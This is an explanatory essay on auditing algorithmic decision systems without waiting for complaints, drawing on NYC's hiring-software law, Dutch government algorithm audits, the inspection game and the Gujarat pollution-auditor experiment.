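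Employers can already get some protection through legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyers and clients confidential. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers work with outside lawyers on a privileged review of their existing bias audits and correct any gaps before the city finds them. A company may conduct a more honest review if it doesn't expect to disclose the findings in court. But applicants and regulators can't see the findings either, and an employer that dislikes them can leave the software unchanged.

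Connecticut has taken a more modest approach that does not require an audit. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a state law that takes effect in October 2027 allows evidence of anti-bias testing to be considered in discrimination cases, but the use of software is no defence. Testing can therefore help an employer's case without making the employer immune. However, an employer that expects bad results still has a reason not to test.

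### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, auditors for New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

They tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with concerns about hiring software. 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Helpline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

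Even a working helpline would not have solved the problem. In its guide, the department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant whose employer illegally failed to tell her about the software would struggle to supply any of this.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook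 for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though both were available.

The gap between one and 17 is large, but the state's figure counts potential violations, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't show how many employers break the law, because the sample came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had done at least part of what the law requires, so neither the department nor the state's auditors could have used the sample to find an employer that used the software and published nothing. The department had particular trouble with employers of that kind, according to 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reposted the Comptroller's newsletter.

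### The department's reply and its incentives

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions, better training and complaint tracking, more thorough reviews of published audits, and more use of the technology office's experts.

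The agency declined the recommendations most likely to uncover hidden violations. It would not study why it received so few complaints or create a process for finding violations without them. It also would not fully investigate all the potential violations the state's auditors had identified, although it might look at some.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors found that it allows proactive enforcement, according to Timko and Schmidt. The department needs no special power to read websites or follow up on federal discrimination cases, both of which the auditors did. It might need special power to make an employer with no published audit explain how it uses its software.

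The department's view that violations are rare depends partly on how few complaints it receives, which is weak evidence of how many employers are breaking the law. Suppose that each employer breaking the law has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a complaint that reaches the department. The department would then have a 90 per cent chance of receiving no complaints in a year if 100 employers were breaking the law, and a 37 per cent chance if 1,000 were.

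The department also has little to gain from looking harder for violations. Checking an audit takes statistical skill that it has been short of, and each violation it finds adds work for the same staff. If it persuades an employer to fix biased software, the people who get interviews as a result will never know that the department helped them. Recovering unpaid wages has much more visible benefits. In September 2026 the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, including $115 million for more than 260,000 workers. An official with a small budget could reasonably prefer such cases, and many workers would agree.

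### What has changed since the audit

The department has become much more active under Sam Levine, who took over in January 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million. The department lacked this expertise when it reviewed the 32 companies.

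It is less clear that hiring software will get much of their time. Levine's immediate priorities include renters, immigrants, hidden fees and advertisements for jobs that companies never intend to fill, according to a later Mondaq article, which does not mention bias audits. That autumn, three city agencies issued a joint statement on enforcement and artificial intelligence, in which the department warned against using algorithms in ways that harm workers or consumers.

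A proposed city law, the POWER Act, might make the department's priorities matter less. It would let individuals and workers sue over unfair or unlawful business practices, and let nonprofit groups sue on behalf of the public, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If courts applied it to Local Law 144, a civil rights group could bring a case without waiting for the department. Individual applicants would still have trouble discovering that they had a case. The new lawsuits could also give employers another reason to avoid creating evidence.

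Gerchick and colleagues recommend the simpler change of requiring employers to send every audit to the enforcement agency for a public archive. They spent hundreds of hours finding audits, and sometimes found that a new report had replaced the old one at the same web address. They found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 had a matching report for 2024. With an archive, the agency could immediately see which employers had missed a year and ask whether they had stopped using the tool. The archive would not reveal employers that had never filed anything.

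The city has also passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### The city's own software

The Comptroller's office has found similar weaknesses in how the city oversees its own algorithms. In 2023 it reviewed a sample of agencies, including the police and the children's services department, and criticised the city's approach as incomplete. When it followed up in 2026, it found that the city had only partly carried out its recommendations.

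Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports some progress, including guidance on generative AI and the beginnings of a process for assessing risks. But the city had no complete list of the tools its agencies used and no formal way for the public to raise concerns about them. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools, much as it relies on employers to decide whether Local Law 144 covers them. A spokesman for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. Without a complete list, nobody can tell whether that reflects better reporting, more tools or both.

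The city council has passed laws creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would address some of this. The office is supposed to examine the tools city agencies use and assess their risks without having to wait for a complaint, and to set up a process for public complaints. It was due to open by June 2026. By late summer the city had set aside money for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

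## The Dutch Court of Audit: examining government algorithms without a complaint

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch ministries every year, has looked for faults in automated systems without waiting for complaints, which New York's enforcement agency declined to do. In 2022 it tested nine government algorithms against a list of requirements, and six failed. The court didn't need a complaint about any of the nine, but a scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch institutions much more willing to look.

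### The childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority penalised families on the mere suspicion of childcare benefit fraud. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes tens of thousands of victims, often people with low incomes or from ethnic minorities. One of them, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 telling her to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. In 2019 the public learned that the authority had used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles.

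*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court's full report on the nine algorithms, says that the authority's benefits department began using a risk model in April 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model used nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority judged discriminatory, and the department stopped using the model in July 2020. Leysner's letter arrived before the model was in use, so the scandal involved more than one piece of software.

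The scandal brought down the government in 2021 (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). Parliament passed a motion calling for an end to discriminatory algorithms, and the Court cited that motion among the concerns that led to its audit. The Court first selected the discredited risk model for testing but left it out because the audit covered only algorithms still in use.

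### How the Court chose and tested nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit started with a list of algorithms from its 2021 report, *Understanding algorithms*, and added others from government inventories, its own audit teams and the press. It then chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be handled carelessly. The Court did not need evidence against a particular algorithm before testing it, but its choice wasn't completely independent of earlier signs of trouble, because press reports helped it build the list.

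The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote some in 2021 after consulting many of the organisations that would have to meet them. The requirements cover governance, data and models, privacy, and IT management, and all four include ethical questions. An algorithm failed if too much risk remained on even one important point.

| Organisation | What its algorithm does | Result |
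|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Estimates the risk in applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
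| Benefits department | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts |
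| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of the same foreign national | Failed on several counts |

The IT management failures mostly concerned access. Six organisations did not know whether only the right employees could see the data or change the algorithm. Complaints are very unlikely to reveal this weakness, since a pensioner cannot know who can edit the code used to decide her application. Much can depend on such code. According to a later document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the system that contains the housing benefit rules calculates €15.8 billion a year in various allowances for 5.7 million households.

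Opacity hindered the Court less than it had hindered outsiders in other cases. The organisations let the Court see the models they used, and the Court's auditors could explain in outline how those models worked. Seven of the nine algorithms used simple techniques, such as decision trees that follow the rules in a law.

### Passport photographs and crime forecasts

The National Office for Identity Data paid a supplier to develop and run an algorithm that checks whether passport photographs are good enough, but the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which features of a photograph the algorithm used and could not check that it still worked as intended. It would not have known if the algorithm had rejected photographs of people from some countries more often than others.

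Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022) collects the organisations' replies. In its reply, the office defended keeping the software in use, saying that an employee always makes the final decision and can overrule the software, and that a photograph that falls short of international standards can cause trouble at a border. The office added that it had received no complaints from the public or from the authorities that issue documents.

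The lack of complaints is weak evidence here, because someone whose photograph is rejected will probably just have another one taken and, like a job applicant, sees only her own result. Elsewhere in the audit, the Court found similar reasoning in organisations that process data in bulk. They often assumed that an algorithm was working correctly because it had produced no error messages, although software can lose a person's record without producing one.

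The police used a learning algorithm, the Crime Anticipation System, to forecast crime by area. It relied on past records, and nobody checked it for bias. Bias could arise if two neighbourhoods each had 100 drug deals a month, but the police patrolled one twice as heavily and recorded 20 deals there and 10 in the other. Software trained on those records would predict twice as much drug dealing in the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood. If the police then sent more patrols there, they would record still more deals, and the forecast would seem to have been right.

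In answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the government argued that using data that do not depend on police activity limits how far the algorithm can reinforce bias. This is a good argument in the case of burglary, which victims usually report. It is much weaker for drug dealing, which the police also use the system to prevent, because they learn of many deals only by looking for them.

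The police rejected the Court's requirements as wrong for police data. They called the system low-risk because it makes forecasts about areas, not decisions about individuals, and because a person always reviews the results. The Court described the replies from the police and the migration service as particularly worrying in its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

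All six failing algorithms stayed in use. The state secretary for digitisation had asked information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using them before the shortcomings were fixed, and their answers satisfied her, but those officers worked within the government. Some organisations had good reasons to continue. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency warned that if it switched off its risk model, some businesses hurt by the pandemic would wait a long time for support or get none. The Court noted that the benefits department needed more people to check applications without its old risk model.

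### What nine algorithms can show

The Court chose algorithms where it expected problems, so its results can't be used to estimate the share of Dutch government algorithms that are deficient. The Court itself warned against drawing general conclusions about the government from them. Even in a random sample of nine, six failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent.

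The audit shows that a public body can find serious weaknesses in working systems before those weaknesses cause a scandal. A collection of known failures, like the 40 campaigns against algorithms, could not have shown this. The three algorithms that passed also make it harder for other organisations to claim that the requirements are impossible to meet.

An algorithm can fail an audit requirement and still make correct decisions. The benefits department may have calculated every housing benefit correctly, even though it could not show who could change the algorithm. For the COVID-19 business support, the Court found no analysis of the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the decisions were right.

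An algorithm could also pass the audit and still make wrong decisions. The algorithm for traffic fines passed partly because the fines agency had agreed standards of service with the vehicle registry and monitored performance. Those controls make mistakes less likely, but an auditor would have to check a sample of fines to learn how many went to the wrong person. The American inspector general did something similar with refusals of care in Medicare Advantage, and so could estimate an error rate, unlike the Dutch auditors.

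### Counting AI systems in 2024

The Court's next large study asked a more basic question, which was how many AI systems the government had. For Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), it asked 70 government organisations to list every system they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years. They listed 433:

| Status | Systems |
|---|---|
| In use | 120 |
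| On trial | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| Unknown | 5 |

The organisations could not show a risk assessment for 54 per cent of the 287 systems in use or on trial. They said they had not made one for 81 systems and did not know whether one existed for another 74. Some of these gaps are understandable, since an organisation may not yet know what data an early experiment will use. But a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment. The organisations also did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected.

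Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 per cent, were in the government's public algorithm register. That figure makes the register look slightly worse than it was, because the 433 include systems that organisations had abandoned and not every system has to be registered. Even if all 22 were in use, they would make up only 18 per cent of the systems in use.

The Court did not check what the organisations told it, and they had a reason to play down the risks. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, puts strict requirements on high-risk systems and almost none on minimal-risk ones. Organisations classified 155 of the 287 systems as minimal-risk and 30 as high-risk. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and they classified them differently, one as minimal-risk, one as limited-risk and one as high-risk. They may have used the systems for different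 purposes, which can affect the classification under the Act. But each organisation decided on its own classification, as New York employers make their own decisions under the city's hiring law.

The count also left out simple rule-based software, because the Court followed the Act's definition of AI, which it read as covering only systems that learn from data. Most of the algorithms in the 2022 audit were technically simple, and some would have been excluded from this count. An agency could therefore have complete records of its AI but no record of the decision tree that determines who gets housing benefit.

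Progress since then has been uneven. The Court has examined algorithms in several of its yearly audits of ministries, including those for justice, social affairs, defence and infrastructure. In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that agencies had still registered too few of their systems, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

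Local government gets less scrutiny, although it uses most of the public sector's AI. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that only a few local audit offices studied AI systems, and only occasionally. Rotterdam's audit office, an exception, warned in 2021 that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using sex and neighbourhood to score people. Compact reports that when a member of parliament asked about local algorithms, the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own.

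### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its own welfare fraud model before relying on it, and abandoned it when the tests went badly. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the model, Smart Check. The city wanted Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, as caseworkers had been doing.

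The designers tried to make the model fair. They used 15 facts about each applicant, such as previous benefits and assets, and left out sex, age and nationality. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. The city then compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups in past cases, and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Leaving nationality out had not prevented this, because other facts about a person can be related to nationality.

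To correct the model, the city changed the weight of different cases in the training data. This reduced the difference between nationalities in a further test on past cases, so the city tried the model on new applications in 2023. In this pilot the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the model that November.

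The correction had balanced the errors in one set of past cases, but this did not guarantee balance among new applicants. A hospital has the same problem when it relies on results a sepsis model achieved elsewhere. If Amsterdam had stopped testing after the correction, it would have been using a biased system that had tested well.

The inspection model helps explain why the city was willing to inspect Smart Check and to stop it. After the childcare scandal, another biased fraud algorithm would have been extremely damaging, so L, the loss from exposure, was high. F, the cost of repair, was low, because the city did not yet rely on Smart Check for its welfare checks and did not have years of wrong decisions to correct. Repair was far more expensive for Robodebt, where the government had already counted on the savings.

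Amsterdam's officials also had a reason to measure fairness, because they had set out to show that fraud detection could be fair. The city already had a public algorithm register, which the Court of Audit had held up as an example. A council representing welfare recipients had objected to the project, so officials could not assume that recipients approved of it. Public criticism of other systems influenced all of this, but the city examined Smart Check without first having a scandal over it.

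### Using errors to decide where to look

A regulator that doesn't wait for complaints still has to decide which systems to examine. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose starting with a system's errors. They argue that organisations making decisions about people act partly on the public's behalf but may use secrecy to serve themselves, and that lopsided errors are a clue that they are doing so.

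Suppose independent reviewers recheck 500 benefit decisions drawn at random and find that 300 of the applicants were entitled to the benefit. The software wrongly refused 36 of those 300 (12 per cent) and wrongly paid four of the other 200 (2 per cent). The agency saves money on wrongful refusals and loses it on wrongful payments, so we would expect this pattern if the agency had designed the software to save money.

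Under the proposal, a strong imbalance of this kind, or a large difference between social groups, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. The agency could rebut it with a good explanation. A cancer screening programme, for example, may sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour. Without a good explanation, the agency would have to reveal more, such as what data it used to train the system. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the first step, publishing error rates, does not help applicants cheat or competitors copy the software.

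The proposal depends on somebody finding out which decisions were wrong, which is difficult. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid their loans. Appeals in Medicare Advantage reveal some wrongful refusals but no wrongful approvals. If American hospitals had checked their risk score against patients' costs, its errors would have looked fairly even for Black and White patients. The proposal works best together with a random sample of decisions and a separate measure of the right answer. With these additions it costs more than it first appears to, although still much less than a full inspection of every system.

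After choosing a system to examine, a regulator has to decide what to ask about it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this decision mathematically for a regulator that can see only a simplified description of a complex model. In their example, a lender wants to take more risk than the regulator would like, so it builds a model that underestimates how often some borrowers will default.

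Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator usually shouldn't insist on a model simple enough to understand completely, because a simple model adapts less well to new information. Requiring one makes sense only if the conflict of interest is large compared with the uncertainty about the future. The regulator could instead allow the complex model and ask for a summary of how it treats borrowers on average. But if the lender has distorted the model for only one borrower in 20, the summary will mostly describe the other 19.

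It is better to ask what drives the mistakes that the lender has a reason to make. When the conflict of interest is simple enough, an audit aimed at it can work as well as seeing the whole model. Blattner and colleagues also find that regulators should generally not punish lenders for bad outcomes alone. A recession can cause loans to default, and a lender that expects to be blamed for this may refuse good borrowers to protect itself.

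This reasoning can help the Dutch auditors narrow their questions, for example to whether a fraud model errs more often in ways that save the agency money or work. But it assumes that the regulator knows where the conflict lies, and the identity office had no obvious interest in rejecting good photographs. It also assumes that failing an audit is disastrous for the organisation, whereas all six of the Dutch algorithms that failed stayed in use.

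### The AI Act's monitoring duties

The AI Act would make some checking continuous, without anyone having to complain first. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The organisation using the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about any risks it finds.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have to report within 15 days of learning about an incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. This duty depends on harm, but the regulator doesn't have to rely on the person harmed to recognise what happened.

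Both duties rely heavily on the provider. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, Dutch government organisations had developed 115 entirely by themselves. If any of those count as high-risk, the same organisation would build, use and monitor the system. An organisation can also meet its duty without finding the fault if it monitors the wrong thing, such as how well a score predicts cost.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding on benefits or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives organisations more time to prepare, but many systems will run for another year or more without being subject to the rules.

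### When most inspections find little

The strongest practical objection to inspecting without a complaint is that most inspections may find nothing serious. Inspectors have limited time, and a regulator that follows up complaints will probably find more faults per visit. Inspections also take up the limited time of the people inspected. One Dutch organisation told the Court that its developers spent so much time on accountability work that it could be paralysing.

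Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much harm a system can do. In the invented example from the inspection model, a serious fault does 50 million of harm and costs 2 million to repair, and an inspection costs 0.3 million. Catching one such fault would save society 48 million after repairs, enough to pay for 160 inspections. The programme would therefore be worthwhile if more than one inspection in 160 found a fault like this.

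Inspection is harder to justify for a small system. If a fault could do only 1 million of harm and would cost 0.2 million to repair, more than three inspections in eight would have to find one. It makes little sense to give software that transcribes interviews the same scrutiny as software that decides pensions. Dutch organisations already use short preliminary checks to decide which systems need a full assessment, which is a reasonable way to save money.

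But the preliminary checks let organisations decide how closely anyone will look at them. A regulator could address this by reclassifying a small random sample of the systems that organisations call minimal-risk. If five out of 20 turned out to be high-risk, the regulator would know that misclassification was common, though not exactly how common. Some workplace safety agencies already choose part of their inspections at random. Reclassifying 20 AI systems would take far less work than fully inspecting all 155 that Dutch organisations described as minimal-risk.

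## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Dutch agencies cannot replace the Court of Audit with a more lenient auditor, but employers in New York City choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software. It is hard to tell from software audits alone how much this arrangement distorts the results, because outsiders rarely have a true figure to compare with the auditor's.

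In a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed how factories' pollution auditors got their work and pay, then measured the pollution again to see which auditors had told the truth. Raji and colleagues argue that anyone designing audits of algorithms should learn from evidence in older fields such as environmental and financial regulation.

### The inspection game

The inspection model in the first section used a fixed chance of exposure. In practice, inspectors look more often when there is more to find, and people break rules more often when inspections are rare. The inspection game describes both choices together. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one AI model answers questions and another audits the answers. The version below simplifies that one.

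A violator gains g from breaking a rule and pays a penalty P if an inspector checks. The inspector spends c on each inspection and gains r for each violation caught, perhaps in public credit or a better chance of promotion. Breaking the rule is worthwhile if g exceeds P times the inspection rate. Inspecting is worthwhile if r times the violation rate exceeds c.

Suppose g = 1, P = 5, c = 1 and r = 4. If nobody inspects, everyone breaks the rule. Each inspection would then earn 4 and cost 1, so inspectors would check everyone. But nobody would break the rule under those conditions, and inspectors would have no reason to continue. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of rates at which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, is where both sides are indifferent:

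inspection rate = g/P = 1/5 = 20 per cent

violation rate = c/r = 1/4 = 25 per cent

Suppose lawmakers double the penalty to 10. If inspectors kept checking 20 per cent of people, the average penalty per violation would be 2, more than the gain of 1, so violations would stop. Inspectors would then find nothing and cut back until they were checking 10 per cent, at which point people would do equally well by breaking the rule or obeying it. The equilibrium violation rate is still 25 per cent because it depends only on c and r, which haven't changed.

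| Change from the starting point | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| Penalty doubled to 10 | 10% | 25% |
| Inspector's reward doubled to 8 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Each inspection of an innocent person costs the inspector an extra 1 | 20% | 40% |

The last row accounts for the trouble an inspector may get into for inspecting people who have done nothing wrong. If that trouble is a loss of f to the inspector, the violation rate becomes (c + f)/(r + f), which here is 2/5.

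If r is less than c, inspectors never inspect, and everyone breaks the rule however large the penalty. New York's enforcement agency may be close to this position because it gains little from finding a faulty bias audit.

These results assume that both sides know all the payoffs, that an inspection always uncovers a violation, and that inspectors care only about their own payoffs. They also assume that inspectors cannot commit in advance to a rate of inspection, which matters a great deal. If a law made them check 25 per cent of people whatever they had found before, the average penalty for a violation would be 1.25 at the original penalty level, more than the gain of 1, so everyone would obey. Inspecting by schedule or random draw can therefore deter violations that would occur if inspectors were free to choose when to inspect.

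Agarwal and colleagues also found that behaviour does not generally settle at the equilibrium rates, so they keep adjusting the rewards as the two models learn. In a test where one AI model wrote code and another checked it, this reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) by as much as 52 per cent.

A private auditor may have even less reason to find violations than an inspector with a small reward. Reporting a violation could cost the auditor next year's fee, which makes the reward r negative. Raising the client's penalty may then make the auditor even less likely to report violations, because the client gains more from a lenient report.

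### How the old audits worked

Gujarat's High Court introduced audits of industrial plants in 1996 because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and to be recertified every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and it could close polluting plants or cut off their electricity.

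Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in their study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a formal review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

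### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half to have audits under new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
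2. **Payment.** A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

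Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might repeat their measurements, so comparing the two sets of measurements showed how they normally behaved.

### What the re-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks.

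The re-checks did not show the cluster of readings just under the limit that the auditors had reported, as they should have if plants had been aiming for that level. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to make a client look good would have no reason to hide a very good result, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe figure without measuring anything.

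The next table covers all the pollutants the researchers compared. Its percentages are approximate, calculated from their estimates.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

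Pollution also fell at those plants by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings varied). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The regulator's penalties help explain why mainly the worst polluters cleaned up, since moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

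The new rules did not lead more plants to file an audit. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants under the new rules filed one, compared with 74 per cent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. Better incentives for auditors would therefore not solve New York's problem of employers who publish nothing.

### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors received more money but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra and report the same figures. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some risk of a re-check.

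The experiment also provides some separate evidence for paying auditors by accuracy. Auditors under the new rules reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began in the second year, while reports under the old system stayed roughly level. But the researchers did not randomly choose who got the bonus, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer programme the people doing the re-checks might begin to collude with auditors.

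### Random safety inspections in California

The Gujarat experiment tested how to make auditors honest, but every plant in it was supposed to be audited. A study of workplace safety in California examined whether inspections do any good when no one has complained.

California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony under the same title, that the improvement lasted at least five years.

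Random selection is useful here because inspections prompted by accidents are hard to evaluate. Suppose a factory normally has 10 injuries a year but has 20 in one unlucky year, and an inspector visits as a result. If it has 10 again the following year, the inspection will seem to have halved injuries even if it did nothing. According to Levine, about half of American workplace safety inspections follow complaints or accidents.

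The researchers also avoided the injury logs that employers keep for safety inspectors. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Insurance claims did not have this problem. Similarly, when an organisation audits its software and starts recording errors properly, the software may seem to have got worse.

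The study is weaker than the clinical trial to which Levine compared it. A US Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw and had to construct a comparison group. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected workplaces. Still, the result is fairly convincing because the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

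The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or closed firms. Their estimate of the effect on sales was too imprecise to be very reassuring, since it was consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. The study measured effects only at inspected workplaces, so the total benefit is larger if the possibility of a random visit makes other employers more careful.

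### When there is no reading to repeat

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second person could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Some software audits are even easier to repeat, because pollution changes from day to day, while two people who calculate an impact ratio from the same applicant file should get exactly the same answer. A city could re-check bias audits this way at little cost and would quickly discover any that used invented data.

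But nobody could re-check whether the software had chosen the right people, because nobody can measure how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Some decisions fall between these extremes. A second doctor can read the file of a patient whose insurer refused to pay for care, but two honest doctors will sometimes disagree. If each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the other, they will disagree in 18 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A bonus for agreement could penalise a careful auditor for the second doctor's mistakes, or encourage auditors to guess what the second doctor will say.

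The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Out of 100 cases, the two honest doctors would disagree in about 18, and the auditor would side with the insurer in about nine of those. An honest auditor would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of siding with the insurer in 16 or more of the 18. The same reasoning exposed the auditors in Gujarat, whose readings differed from the re-checks mostly in the direction their clients wanted. But comparing disagreements would not reveal cases where both doctors made the same mistake.

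The plants also had no say in what their auditors measured, because the regulator required a standard report on a fixed list of pollutants. Audits of algorithms often have no such list, so a client and its auditor can agree to examine only part of a system.

### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the auditing firm ORCAA after critics said its algorithms were biased. In January 2021, HireVue issued a press release quoting the audit's conclusion that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit had examined one hiring test, for people early in their careers. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that ORCAA interviewed employees, customers and job candidates, among others, but did not examine the software's code or training data.

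Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said that using a careful analysis as marketing material undermined the whole field.

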